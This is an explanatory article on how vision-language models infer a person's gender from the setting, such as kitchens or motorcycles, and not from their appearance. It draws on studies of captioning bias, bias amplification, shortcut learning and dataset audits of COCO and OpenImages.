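# Context shortcuts in vision-language models: inferring a person's gender from the setting instead of their appearance

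## What it means to infer gender from the setting

A vision-language model (VLM) is a computer model trained on images and text together. Many VLMs describe photographs, and a description of a person often contains a gendered word such as "man" or "her". A model can base that word on the person's appearance, but it can also use the setting, because in the training photographs and captions, kitchens appear with women, and motorcycles with men, more often than they would if setting and gender were unrelated. A context shortcut is a learned rule that predicts a person's gender from the setting. The rule works when the usual pairing holds, but it misidentifies a man in a kitchen as a woman.

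In an early example, a model labeled a man standing at a stove "woman". Wired, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *‘Gender bias’?*, picked out the photograph from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), *Men Also Like Shopping*. The model filled in a small table for each image instead of writing sentences, listing the activity (cooking) and whoever or whatever plays each role in it (agent: woman).

Captioning models made the same kind of mistake in full sentences. *Women also Snowboard* (Hendricks, Burns and colleagues, 2018) shows an image of a woman that a standard captioning model of the time described as "A man sitting at a desk with a laptop computer". A heat map showed that the laptop, not the woman, contributed most to the word "man". The longer version of the study (Burns, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of the opposite error, where a model used the word "woman" for a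 man with an umbrella, an object that appears more often with women.

Their other example is more awkward because the caption is correct. The model wrote "A man holding a tennis racquet on a tennis court", and the player was a man, but the heat map again peaked somewhere other than the player. Burns and colleagues describe such a caption as right for the wrong reasons, because the model based the correct word on evidence that wasn't about the person. It might well have used the same word for a woman on the same court.

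### Where the gendered word gets chosen

A generative VLM writes text about an image. It cuts the image into small patches, and an image encoder turns each patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In current models these vectors pass through the same network layers as the words of the prompt, as Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) explain in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*. The text decoder then produces the answer one word (strictly, one word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability

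p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, I),

where I is the image and w₁ to wₜ₋₁ are the words already written. The captioning models of 2018 had a different image encoder and a simpler decoder, but they took this same step.

I is the whole image, so the expression does not separate the cook from the kitchen. Suppose the caption so far is "A". Burns and colleagues use illustrative probabilities of 0.5 for "woman", 0.3 for "person" and 0.2 for "man". A decoder that always takes the most likely word writes "woman". If a stove in the background had raised the probability of "woman" from 0.25 to 0.5, the stove would have changed the caption. A rise from 0.90 to 0.95 would also be a real influence, but a reader could not detect it from the caption, because the decoder would write "woman" either way.

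Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) measured these probabilities directly in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*. They gave six open models a photograph of someone at work and the start of a sentence, such as "The doctor and", then compared the probability of "his" with that of "her". One model, MiniCPM-o 2.6, gave "his" the higher probability for 19 of 69 women and made no errors on 69 men. Phi-3.5-vision gave "her" the higher probability for 9 of 69 men and made no errors on women. When the same two models wrote free captions for ordinary photographs, the error counts for men and women differed by one image in 1,065. A free caption can use "person", which Xiang and colleagues count as correct, but the comparison of "his" with "her" has no neutral option. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the setting, because the prompt names the occupation. The word "doctor"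 may cause an error that would otherwise be attributed to a stethoscope in the photograph.

A dual-encoder VLM such as CLIP writes nothing. One encoder turns the image into a single vector u, another turns a sentence into a vector v, and the output is a matching score, the cosine similarity

s = u · v / (|u| |v|).

The person in a photograph is classified by gender only when someone compares scores, for instance by checking whether the image matches "a photo of a woman" better than "a photo of a man". Here too, one vector represents the entire photograph, so kitchen tiles can raise the match with "woman" just as a face can.

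### Where the person ends

The setting is everything in the image except the person: place, objects, background and overall colour. Appearance is what is visible of the person: face, hair, body and, in most studies, clothing. This distinction is harder to apply to an actual photograph.

Clothing is the main difficulty in separating setting from appearance. Burns and colleagues count a dress as evidence about the person, but concede that this may not suit every application. Yet they also list the tie, along with the skateboard and the motorcycle, among objects that tend to appear with men. Marin-Llobet and colleagues define appearance more narrowly. They use pictures of faceless or covered figures and treat scene, clothing and colour all as contextual cues. When they changed the clothing from blue to pink, the male association inside the models weakened substantially. They attribute this to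 the cultural meaning of the colour, whereas Burns and colleagues' approach would class it as a response to appearance.

Bhargava (2019), in *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models*, calls the criterion for separating a person from the setting subjective and considers three: the face, a mask that follows the outline of the body, and a rectangular box around the person. Faces were impractical because a detector could not find one in most of the photographs. A box always works, but it includes some of the background and whatever the person is holding, so a tennis racquet can count as part of the person in a study that uses boxes and part of the setting in a study that uses lists of detected objects. Pose is even harder to classify because it can't be separated from the body, yet a serving arm reveals the tennis court, and its outline remains even when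 the figure is blacked out.

I doubt there is a correct border to be found.

 What matters is that a study states where it cuts, because any figure for "reliance on the setting" grows or shrinks with the cut.

### From setting to gender, and from gender to everything else

Work on gender bias in VLMs often mixes two associations. In the first, the model infers gender from the setting, such as describing a person as a woman because there is a stove in the image. In the second, the model infers objects, traits or jobs from gender, such as associating an image of a woman with "apron", "friendly" or "nurse". Only the first is a context shortcut, but a large share of the literature measures the second.

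*Worst of Both Worlds* (2021) compares a model's confidence about an object when the person beside it is a man or a woman. The model was more confident about a purse or an apron when the person was a woman, and about a briefcase or a beer when the person was a man. *Images Speak Louder than Words* (2024) counts the absent objects that a model falsely detects. False detections of most indoor objects were more common in images of women, and those of most outdoor objects, such as vehicles, were more common in images of men. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2025) tests newer models with questions like "Is this person selfish?" and compares how often the answer is "Yes" for men and for women. For CLIP, it uses the search "A photo of a doctor" and counts the men and women among the top results.

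These designs do say something about the shortcut. In the training data the association is symmetrical, by Bayes' rule:

P(woman | apron) = P(apron | woman) · P(woman) / P(apron).

If aprons are more common with women than with people in general, then an apron is evidence for a woman. A model that has learned to expect aprons with women could also have learned to infer a woman from an apron, but it does not necessarily use the association both ways. When a face is visible, the model may infer gender from the face, ignore the apron, and still report aprons that are not there whenever it sees a woman. Showing that gender affects which objects a model reports therefore makes a shortcut from objects to gender plausible but does not demonstrate one. Hirota and colleagues also investigate a confound: men and women appear in different surroundings in real photographs, so a model that responds differently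 to their pictures may be responding to the surroundings.

Some measures have no direction at all. Zhao and colleagues score the bias of an activity towards men as

b(cooking, man) = c(cooking, man) / [c(cooking, man) + c(cooking, woman)],

where c counts how often the two labels occur together. For cooking the score was 33% in the training data and 16% in the model's output. It falls when the model labels a male cook "woman". It also falls when the model sees a woman doing something else and labels the activity "cooking". Their model scores activity and person jointly, so the drop alone cannot tell these errors apart. The man at the stove is a clear instance of a wrong gender label, but he is one photograph.

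Both associations can operate within one caption. The setting can lead the model to write a gendered word, which can then lead it to mention particular clothes, because captions tend to begin with their subject and every later word depends on the earlier ones. Bhargava attributes the suit and tie in the caption "a man in a suit and tie standing in a bathroom" to the word "man" before them.

### Whose judgement the labels record

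To count errors, researchers need to know each person's gender, but nobody asked the people in the photographs. Much of this work uses COCO, a public collection of photographs, most of which have five captions by human annotators. Burns and colleagues, following Zhao and colleagues, label an image "woman" if at least one caption contains that word and none contains "man", and vice versa. They stress that the label describes outward appearance, not sex or gender identity. Because the labels record perceived gender, nearly always as binary, an "error" means that the model disagreed with the annotators. Such data cannot show how a model treats non-binary people or anyone whose gender the annotators misjudged.

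Annotators also infer gender from the setting. Bhargava reproduces a COCO photograph of a motorcyclist doing a wheelie. The rider's gender is impossible to see, but three of the five annotators wrote "man". Under the rule above, the image would count as a man, and a model that inferred "man" from the motorcycle would be marked correct. Another photograph shows a woman in a wetsuit with a surfboard, and two of five annotators called her a man. The rule would discard that image because its captions contain both "man" and "woman".

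Researchers commonly discard images in which a person's gender is unclear, which removes much of the evidence about whether models infer gender from the setting. According to *BioPro* (2025), one annotated portion of COCO has 10,780 images with an explicit gender label and 3,410, nearly a quarter of the total, labeled "unsure", often because the person is hidden or seen from behind. Xiang and colleagues leave the unsure images out of their captioning test, which makes the labels more reliable but the test easier.

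### Why accuracy cannot settle the matter

The same problem occurs in tasks that don't involve gender. The *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2023) cites the standard example of waterbirds, in which a classifier can learn to recognise water instead of the bird. The classifier will do well as long as the waterbirds are pictured on water.

Let q be the share of test images in which the setting points to the same gender as the label. Overall accuracy is then

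A = q · A(agree) + (1 − q) · A(conflict).

When q = 0.9, the setting agrees with the person's gender in 90% of images. A model that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of image scores 95% overall, and so does a model that is always right when the setting agrees but right only half the time when it conflicts. A rule that used only the setting would score 90%. Nearly all the information for distinguishing these cases comes from the conflicting images, and an ordinary test set has few of them.

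This matters more now that plain errors are rare. The standard captioning model in the 2018 study put the wrong gender on 12.8% of its COCO test images. On a different set of 238 photographs, the six models that Xiang and colleagues tested without examples in the prompt made between one and seven errors each. These low counts are good evidence that current models usually get the gender right when the person is easy to see, but weak evidence about why, because the test does not put the person's appearance in conflict with the setting. Marin-Llobet and colleagues found that models which report a visible gender accurately still answered "male" for most occupations when the figure was ambiguous and the question forced a choice.

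Scores for caption quality are even less help. One of them, CLIPScore, uses CLIP's matching score to grade how well a caption fits its image. Xiang and colleagues gave Phi-3.5-vision eight example captions, either all about men or all about women. With male examples, its error rate was 1.88 percentage points higher for women, and with female examples it was 2.14 points higher for men. CLIPScore barely changed, from 32.00 to 31.73, because a caption with one wrong word is still mostly good. Testing whether the model chose a gendered word from the cook or the stove requires collecting or making pictures in which the stove suggests a different gender from the cook's appearance, or covering one of them up.

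## Why training on captioned photographs produces the shortcut

Even a well-trained model can use the setting to infer gender. If a photograph shows a blurred figure at a stove, and two thirds of the people in kitchen photographs are women, "woman" is the better guess. It helps to work out how much a model would rely on the setting if it used all the evidence perfectly before asking why trained models rely on it too much.

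### How much weight the setting deserves

Write S for the setting and X for the person's appearance. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, gives

P(woman | S, X) / P(man | S, X) = [P(woman | S) / P(man | S)] × [P(X | woman) / P(X | man)].

The first factor on the right is the odds of "woman" given the setting alone. The second is a likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more often this appearance occurs among women than among men. The formula assumes that setting and appearance are independent given gender, meaning, for example, that men in kitchens look like men anywhere else.

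Suppose that the odds of "woman" in a kitchen are 2:1 and that the cook is a man. The numbers here are invented.

| View of the man | Likelihood ratio | Odds of "woman" | Probability of "woman" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1:50 | 2:50 | 4% |
| Poor | 1:1.5 | 2:1.5 | 57% |
| None | 1:1 | 2:1 | 67% |

The kitchen doubles the odds of "woman" in every row, but its effect on the caption depends on how clearly the person can be seen. With a clear view, the probability of "woman" rises from 2% to 4%, so "man" is still much likelier. With a poor view, it rises from 40% to 57%, which makes "woman" the likelier word.

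The independence assumption often fails, and clothing is again a difficult case. Suppose aprons are three times as common on women as on men overall, but only because more women are photographed in kitchens, where both sexes wear them equally often. Once the kitchen is known, the apron adds no information, and the odds that the person is a woman stay at 2:1. A model that treats the two clues as independent multiplies 2:1 by 3:1 and gets 6:1, or 86%, because it counts the kitchen twice.

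If a model behaves at all like this calculation, covering the person should increase the influence of the setting. Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025), in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, observed this in BLIP, a captioning VLM from 2022. They removed the object words from each caption and trained a classifier to guess the object from the remaining words, including the gendered one. Their score, from −100 to 100, rises when the classifier guesses better from the model's captions than from human captions. It was 10 for the original photographs, 17 with the person partly masked, 29 with the person's whole outline masked and 33 with a box over the person.

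Even a perfect observer would rely on the setting when the person can't be seen, so the rise is not evidence of a fault. The score of 10 for untouched photographs is more suggestive of one, because the baseline is human captions of the same images. But the classifier can also use verbs and other leftover words, so the score doesn't measure only the link between object and gender.

### How choosing one word exaggerates the data

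Suppose a model captions 300 kitchen photographs that give no visible sign of the person's gender, and 200 of them show women, the same share as in the training data. A perfect model assigns "woman" a probability of 67% each time. If it must write a gendered word and always chooses the more likely one, it calls all 300 people women, even though every probability was correct.

This is one source of bias amplification, in which a model's outputs pair a gender with an activity or object more often than its training data do. Drawing the word at random, with "woman" in two thirds of cases, would restore the proportion in the training data but lower accuracy from 67% to 56%, because the word drawn would often be wrong for the photograph.

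Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, worked out how the effect depends on the quality of the evidence. They considered an ideal classifier with two classes, where p is the share of the commoner class and D is the distance between the classes' average feature values, measured in standard deviations. It predicts the commoner class too often by

B = 1 − p − (1 − p) Φ(β + D/2) − p Φ(β − D/2), with β = −log(p / (1 − p)) / D,

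where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a kitchen with p = 2/3, a clear view with D = 3 gives "woman" in 67% of outputs, almost exactly the true share. At D = 1 the figure is 78%, and at D = 0.5 it is 92%. Leino and colleagues also show that this part of the amplification is unavoidable in the sense that any correction makes the classifier less accurate.

Zhao and colleagues measured amplification in trained models in 2017. They ran their joint model of activity and person on imSitu, a collection of photographs labeled with activities and roles. For each activity or object o and gender g, they compared the share b*(o, g) in the training data with the share b̃(o, g) in the predictions. Their measure is

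(1/|O|) Σ [b̃(o, g) − b*(o, g)], summed over pairs with b*(o, g) > 1/2,

where |O| is the number of activities or objects. Besides the fall from 33% to 16% for cooking, the male share fell from 40% to 12% for serving. Tuning, 88% male in the training data, became entirely male. The average amplification was much smaller, at 0.050 (5 percentage points) for 212 activities and 0.036 for 66 objects in COCO, but Zhao and colleagues found that it grew with the imbalance in the training data. Activities with at least 70% of one gender had an average of 0.072.

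These results are for labeling models from 2017. Without example captions, the worst of the six VLMs that Xiang and colleagues tested made seven errors on 238 photographs. Those errors could have changed the overall share of men by at most 3 percentage points, though the shift for a single object could be larger.

The forced choice appears to account for most, but not all, of the amplification in the older models. *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization* (Jia, Meng and colleagues, 2020) measured amplification on the same imSitu task, using both the model's top predictions and the probabilities behind them. Amplification was 0.097 in the top predictions, about twice the value that Zhao and colleagues had reported, and 0.032 in the probabilities.

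If the probabilities had matched the training frequencies, the second number would have been close to zero. So choosing the likelier label caused much of the amplification, but not all of it. When Jia and colleagues adjusted the probabilities to remove their amplification, the top predictions still had an amplification of 0.067. They suspect overfitting, because the model's probabilities became more extreme as it overfitted, but they leave the cause open.

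### When most of the people are men

In COCO, men outnumber women by about 2.5 to 1. This imbalance makes a model trained on the dataset more likely to say "man" for any photograph, while a kitchen in the photograph makes it more likely to say "woman".

*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) uses ovens to show how this affects Zhao and colleagues' measure. Among COCO images labeled as a man or a woman, men appear in 71% overall but 56% of those with an oven. The ratio of women to men is about 0.40 overall and about 0.79 with an oven, so an oven nearly doubles the odds of "woman", but "man" is still the better guess. The trained model went further, predicting men in only about 46% of its oven images.

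Zhao and colleagues' measure classes the oven as a male object because 56% is more than half. It therefore counts the fall to 46% as negative amplification, as if the model had weakened a stereotype, although the model had strengthened the link between ovens and women. The measure also fails on balanced data, as *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* identified in 2019 and *DPA* (2024) repeats. An activity with exactly 50% men never passes the cut-off of one half, so it adds nothing to the score, whatever the model predicts.

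Wang and Russakovsky changed the test for a link. They ask whether a gender and an object occur together more often than their separate frequencies would imply, which makes the oven a female object. They also split the measure by direction. For the direction from object to gender, the change is

P(predicted man | object present) − P(man | object present),

with the object taken from the data's labels instead of the model's output. Keyboards show why this matters. In Zhao and colleagues' results, the male share for keyboards rose from 70% to 83%, which could mean too many men or too many keyboards. On images that really contain a keyboard, the model predicted "man" 78% of the time, and on images of men it predicted keyboards too rarely. The excess came from the gender prediction.

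However, part of that excess arose because the model predicted "man" too often across all images, with or without keyboards. It predicted "man" for 75.6% of them, when the true share was 71.2%. After Wang and Russakovsky moved the decision threshold so that the overall share matched, the average amplification on COCO fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' correction had only reduced it to 0.021.

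A general surplus of "man" explains nearly all of the COCO average, which is a serious objection to reading that average as evidence of many separate stereotypes. The objection does not rule out the shortcut, because an average can hide errors in opposite directions. When Wang and Russakovsky trained their own classifier, with matched thresholds and the corrected measure, they still found amplification from objects to gender of 0.027, with a 95% interval of about 0.014 to 0.039.

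### What the training objective rewards

Nothing in the standard training objective distinguishes evidence about the person from evidence about the room. A captioning model learns by minimising the cross-entropy loss

L = −Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, I),

where wₜ is the word that the human annotator wrote. Consider only kitchen photographs with no view of the person, and only the words "woman" and "man". If the model gives "woman" a probability p, its average loss is

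−(2/3) log p − (1/3) log(1 − p).

The loss is lowest at p = 2/3, where it equals 0.637. A model that ignored the kitchen and kept p at 1/2 would have a loss of 0.693. Training lowers the loss, so it moves the model towards using the kitchen. Annotators who guess gender from the setting strengthen the link between kitchen and gender.

Dual-encoder models such as CLIP have a contrastive loss instead. Training takes a batch of images with their captions and computes the matching score sᵢⱼ of every image i with every caption j. The loss for image i is

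−log [exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)],

where τ is a scaling constant. It falls when an image matches its own caption better than the other captions in the batch. Suppose the right caption is "a woman cooking in a kitchen" and no other caption in the batch mentions a kitchen. The kitchen alone then identifies the caption, and recognising the person's gender gains almost nothing. Meanwhile, if "woman" is commoner in kitchen captions than in others, a higher match between kitchen tiles and the word "woman" lowers the loss across many batches. Both effects follow from the formula, but it gives no indication of how large they are in a trained CLIP.

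So far this explains why a model learns to use the setting, but not why it would give the setting more weight than the odds calculation does.

### Why easy features crowd out harder ones

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues define a shortcut in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) as a decision rule that works on test data resembling the training data but fails when the data differ systematically. In a toy experiment, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. Every training star was in the top right or bottom left of the image, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. The network classified new images correctly as long as this pattern held. When position no longer indicated the class, its accuracy dropped to chance, because it had learned position instead of shape.

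Networks can also learn shortcuts from the backgrounds of real photographs. Geirhos and colleagues cite networks that recognised cows on grass but not on a beach, and one that described an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. They attribute these shortcuts to a combination of the training data, the loss, the network's architecture and the optimisation method. In their view, more data does not reliably help because large collections contain systematic pairings too.

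Using an informative background is not always excessive, though, and most demonstrations of shortcuts do not separate sensible use from overuse. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, do separate them. They define shortcut bias as

bias = reliance of the trained model − reliance of the optimal classifier,

where reliance measures how closely the decisions follow the shortcut feature as opposed to the intended one. In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape gave information about the correct class. The network, a standard image classifier called ResNet-18, relied too much on whichever feature served as the shortcut when its shape covered more pixels. This held even when the larger shape predicted the class less reliably than the smaller one. In separate experiments on artificial data, deeper networks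 had a larger bias, while linear models had little.

The result is directly relevant to photographs of people, because a kitchen may fill most of the image and the cook's face only a small part. By the odds calculation, a small but sharp face should still outweigh the room, but Hermann and colleagues give a reason why it might not. They suggest that size may explain the influence of backgrounds generally.

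Simplicity has a similar effect. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made images by placing a handwritten digit above a small photograph. One class always paired a zero with a car, and the other a one with a truck, so either half was enough to determine the class. After training, the network's performance dropped to chance when the researchers shuffled the digits between images. It hardly changed when they shuffled the photographs instead, so the network had learned nothing useful about cars and trucks.

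Shah and colleagues found that networks trained on artificial data could rely entirely on a simple feature that allowed at most 95% accuracy and ignore more complex ones that allowed 100%. This is clearly overuse of the simple feature, although the researchers designed the data to elicit it.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a mechanism for why further training doesn't correct the problem. Training changes a network in proportion to the gradient of the loss, and for a choice between two words, the gradient from one image has size 1 − p(correct word). Once the network can confidently predict the correct word from the setting, that gradient is small, so the image contributes little to learning anything else.

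A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a setting goes with one gender in a share q of the images. At the start every word has a probability of one half, so the average gradient available for learning about appearance is 0.5. After the model has learned the setting, the typical images each contribute 1 − q and the untypical ones each contribute q, for an average of

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

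For the 2:1 kitchen this is 0.44, so the signal for learning appearance barely drops. For q = 0.9 it is 0.18, a fall of nearly two thirds. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Captioning Systems* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2021) reports a pairing this strong in COCO, where 90% of the surfboard images contain only men. Starvation should therefore be a bigger problem for surfboards than for kitchens. It is never complete in this calculation, because the atypical images still produce large gradients.

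*Gradient Starvation* proves that, in a simplified, linearised network with two coupled features, strengthening the dominant feature lowers the network's final response to the other. The paper also tests a network on telling blond from dark hair in celebrity portraits, where blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images. The network was right on 94.6% of test images overall but on only 40.4% of the worst group. Gender was the shortcut in this test, whereas in the kitchen case it is the target. Hair is plainly visible in most portraits, so a network that used the statistics rationally would be unlikely to make so many errors.

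Another of the paper's tests is weaker evidence of overuse. The network had to classify handwritten digits whose colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of training images, and it failed when the colours were reversed. But a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape alone could give at most 75% accuracy. Colour was the better clue in the training data, and an ideal classifier would also have followed it whenever colour and shape disagreed.

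A model might fit the few photographs of men in kitchens in its training set, where the setting suggests the wrong gender, by memorising them instead of learning what men look like. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) reports a similar result in a linear experiment, where a perfectly reliable feature was available alongside a shortcut with larger numerical values. The trained model used the shortcut for the examples where it worked and overfitted to the rest, in effect memorising them. The final loss was around one billionth, so training had not got stuck. The paper attributes the result to the way gradient-based training tends towards the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes, which a feature with large values makes easier to achieve.

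A kitchen also supplies many weak clues, such as tiles, pans, a kettle and a fridge. Leino and colleagues found that gradient descent gives too much weight to weak features when training examples are scarce, and that the combined error favours whichever class has more of these features. The effect shrank as they added data. This fits with Geirhos and colleagues' scepticism about scale, because more data improves the estimate of how strongly a kettle indicates a woman but doesn't remove a real correlation. A VLM trained on billions of images might accurately estimate how strongly the objects in a common kitchen indicate gender and still misjudge those in a rare kind of workshop.

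Almost all of these experiments used small classifiers or artificial images. They show that ordinary training can make a model rely on an easy feature more than the statistics justify. We would need to test a current VLM directly to know whether it does this for gender, and for which settings.

### Habits of the text decoder

A generative model also relies on the words it has already written, and Burns and colleagues note that learned word patterns can bias a caption regardless of what the photograph shows. In an ordinary caption, the gendered word comes early, often right after "A", before any mention of a stove or surfboard. The preceding words therefore contain little information about the setting, and the learned patterns mostly reproduce the overall majority of men in the training captions.

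The training objective can strengthen these habits. Tang and colleagues compared four captioning models trained in two ways, with cross-entropy alone or with additional training that directly rewarded similarity to human captions. The additional training improved the similarity score, but it also made three models call women men more often, by an average of 5.1 percentage points. In the fourth model, it raised the error rate for men by about 4 points.

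All four models also used neutral words such as "person" less often after the additional training. In one of them, the share of neutral captions for women fell from 25.5% to 15.8%. A plausible explanation is that human captions usually contain a gendered word, so guessing a gender brings a higher average reward than writing "person". The models date from 2021 or earlier, and current VLMs go through different kinds of additional training, so these numbers do not apply to them. Any reward that favours specific words over cautious ones would still encourage guessing.

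### Whether using the setting is a mistake

Burns and colleagues accept that context helps in most vision tasks. A small grey shape beside a computer is probably a mouse, and a model that ignored the computer would do worse. Zhao and colleagues point out that a model can correctly infer a spatula from cooking when the spatula is hard to see. On this view, gender is one more thing to infer from incomplete evidence, and a model that ignores the kitchen around a person loses information.

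Suppose the view in the invented kitchen is poor, so a person's appearance points to the right gender only 60% of the time, which corresponds to the likelihood ratio of 1.5 used above. A model that uses appearance alone is right for 60% of women and 60% of men. A model that also uses the kitchen's 2:1 odds in favor of women always writes "woman", because even a person who looks more like a man has a 57% chance of being a woman. Its overall accuracy rises to 67% because it is right for every woman, but it is wrong for every man.

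The gain also depends on new photographs having a similar share of women among the cooks. If the model is used on photographs in which half the cooks are men, the rule that uses the setting is right 50% of the time, while appearance alone is still right 60% of the time. The two rules are equally accurate when 60% of the cooks are women. When the person is clearly visible, both rules give the same word in nearly every case, so they differ mainly on people who are small, blurred, turned away or partly hidden.

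Results from older captioning models fit this pattern. Tang and colleagues selected a COCO test set with equal numbers of men and women, in which each type of object appeared about equally often with both. The models' average gender error rate rose from 7.7% on the usual test set to 12.1% on the balanced one, where they gave the wrong gender for 16.7% of women and 7.7% of men.

With one woman for every three men, roughly the ratio in COCO, those same error rates would average about 10%. Including more women would therefore account for around half of the increase, and the changed settings for roughly the other half.

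Accuracy also counts all errors equally, which is part of the dispute. Errors from a context shortcut fall on people in settings associated with the other gender, such as a man in a kitchen or a woman on a snowboard, so each error repeats a stereotype. Burns and colleagues conclude that gendered words should rest on visual evidence about the person, even when a guess from the setting would have been correct. Geirhos and colleagues' definition allows for this position, because the intended rule depends on what people want the system to do. Readers take the word "woman" in a caption as a report of what is visible in the photograph, and a blind user who relies on the caption cannot tell when the model inferred the word from a stove instead.

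Wang and Russakovsky question whether the model should predict gender at all. They suggest considering replacing "man" and "woman" with "person" in every caption where the application allows, which would prevent the model from learning to infer gender from the setting. They still see a use for gender labels, ideally self-reported, in checking whether a model treats groups differently.

The 67% accuracy in the kitchen example looked like an improvement because the model had to choose between "man" and "woman". If it can also write "person", it can use that word when the view is poor and keep the gendered words for clear views, where the kitchen hardly affects the answer. The caption loses some detail, but it no longer misidentifies every man in a kitchen whose face is turned away.

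## Dataset audits: how much a photograph reveals about gender outside the person

Researchers can measure how much the settings in real photographs reveal about gender without testing a vision-language model. They alter every image in a collection, for instance by putting a black box over the person, and train a classifier to predict the gender label from what is left. If the classifier beats chance on new images with the same alteration, the altered images still contain some information about gender.

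Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, ran many of these tests on COCO and on OpenImages, another large public collection. They trained a new ResNet-50 image classifier for each alteration, since one trained on ordinary photographs might fail on the altered ones only because alterations such as black boxes were missing from its training data.

Each score is an AUC, the chance that the classifier gives a random image of a woman a higher "female" score than a random image of a man. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. Men make up 69.2% of the labeled COCO images, so a classifier that always answered "man" would be right 69.2% of the time, but its AUC would be 50%. When Meister and colleagues repeated the COCO tests with equal numbers of men and women, no score changed by more than 2 points.

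### Covering the person step by step

| What the classifier received | COCO | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 93.4% | 81.1% |
| Only the box around the person | 93.0% | 89.6% |
| Only the person, on black | 92.7% | – |
| Setting, with the person's outline filled in | 79.6% | – |
| Setting, with a box over the person | 70.8% | 63.1% |
| Only the filled-in outline | 74.8% | – |
| Only the filled-in box | 58.0% | 62.2% |
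| List of objects in the image | 75.4% | 63.3% |
| Average colour of the image | 58.0% | 59.1% |

Removing the whole background from COCO photographs lowered the classifier's AUC by less than one point. Hiding only the face lowered it slightly more, to 92.0%, although face detectors miss many of the faces in COCO.

With the person's outline filled in and the setting left intact, the AUC for predicting gender was 79.6%. Some of that comes from the outline, which can show long hair or a skirt and gave an AUC of 74.8% on its own. Covering the person with a box hides the outline and lowers the AUC to 70.8%.

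Women fill 18% of a COCO image on average and men 13%, so a large box suggests a woman. This clue inflates the 70.8% as a measure of how much the setting reveals. The box also covers parts of the setting, such as a racquet or the nearest edge of a stove, which lowers the figure.

A rough calculation can correct for the size and position of the box. Let z = Φ⁻¹(AUC), where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. If two clues are independent given gender, and their scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the best combination of them has

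z² (both) = z² (first) + z² (second).

Subtracting the box in this way leaves about 69% for the COCO settings. For OpenImages it leaves only 55% to 60%, depending on whether Meister and colleagues filled the box with black or white. Much of the apparent effect of the setting in OpenImages may therefore come from how large people appear in the frame.

### Objects and colours

To test how much objects alone reveal about gender, Meister and colleagues gave a simpler classifier a list of which of COCO's 80 object types appeared in each image. This classifier scored 75.4%, higher than the network that saw the setting with a box over the person. One likely reason is that the list includes ties and handbags, which the box usually covers. Another is that human annotators had already identified the objects.

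The objects most predictive of men included the skateboard, tie and snowboard, and those most predictive of women included the hair drier, handbag and teddy bear. The 14 most gendered objects alone gave an AUC of 72.1%, but ten objects chosen at random still gave 58.0%, and thirty gave 66.8%. Deleting a few stereotyped objects from the photographs would therefore leave many weaker clues.

The OpenImages list is odder, with the tiara and the bathtub among its ten most "male" objects and the shotgun and the ambulance among its ten most "female" ones. The classifier assigned weights to 599 object types, and a rare object can get a large weight from a handful of photographs, so these rankings are not a reliable list of stereotypes.

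A model given only a photograph's mean levels of red, green and blue still scores 58.0% at predicting gender on COCO. Meister and colleagues suggest that many of the men are on grassy sports fields, while many of the women are lighter-skinned and photographed close up. If so, part of the colour signal comes from the person's skin, not the setting. Shrinking COCO images to 28 by 28 pixels gave 61.9% in colour but 51.9% in greyscale, so almost all the usable information at that size was in the colour. Hirota and colleagues also found that colour, objects and background each predicted gender well above chance in four datasets used to measure gender bias.

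To test whether these pairings hold across datasets, Meister and colleagues trained on COCO and tested on OpenImages, then did the reverse. With a box over the person, the AUCs were 60.7% and 57.9%, which they take as a sign that the same gender cues may be common across datasets. The first result is weak evidence about settings, because a classifier trained on COCO boxes with no setting at all scored 63.2% on OpenImages, so box size alone could account for the transfer. In the other direction, the box alone gave 54.4%, which leaves room for a modest shared contribution from the setting.

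### Why a strong clue adds so little

The setting carries a good deal of information about gender in COCO, but it adds little when the person is visible because the person's appearance already settles most cases. If the person alone gives 92.7% and the setting alone gives 70.8%, the formula above puts the best possible combination at 94.0%, and the classifier that saw the whole photograph reached 93.4%.

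The small gain doesn't prove that the classifier ignored the setting, because in ordinary test images the kitchen and the cook's appearance usually suggest the same gender.

In OpenImages, the setting seems to have made gender harder to classify. Keeping only the box around the person raised the AUC from 81.1% to 89.6%, perhaps because the classifier no longer had to find a small figure in a busy scene. A classifier trained on whole COCO photographs also did better on OpenImages, at 91.2%, than one trained on OpenImages itself, so the pictures contained information about gender that the OpenImages classifier missed. Every score in the table is therefore a lower bound on how much of this information the pictures contain, and an AUC near 50% would not show that they contain none.

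The larger limit is that a given VLM may not use the cues an audit finds. Meister and colleagues trained their classifiers only to predict gender, whereas a VLM learns from whole captions and may weigh the same objects differently. They note that a model trained for another task need not pick up these cues. Marin-Llobet and colleagues found that an internal measure of gender in current VLMs stayed near zero for an empty construction site and shifted only when they added a man or a woman. But an empty site has no one to describe, so this result doesn't rule out an effect of the site when it contains a person whose gender is unclear.

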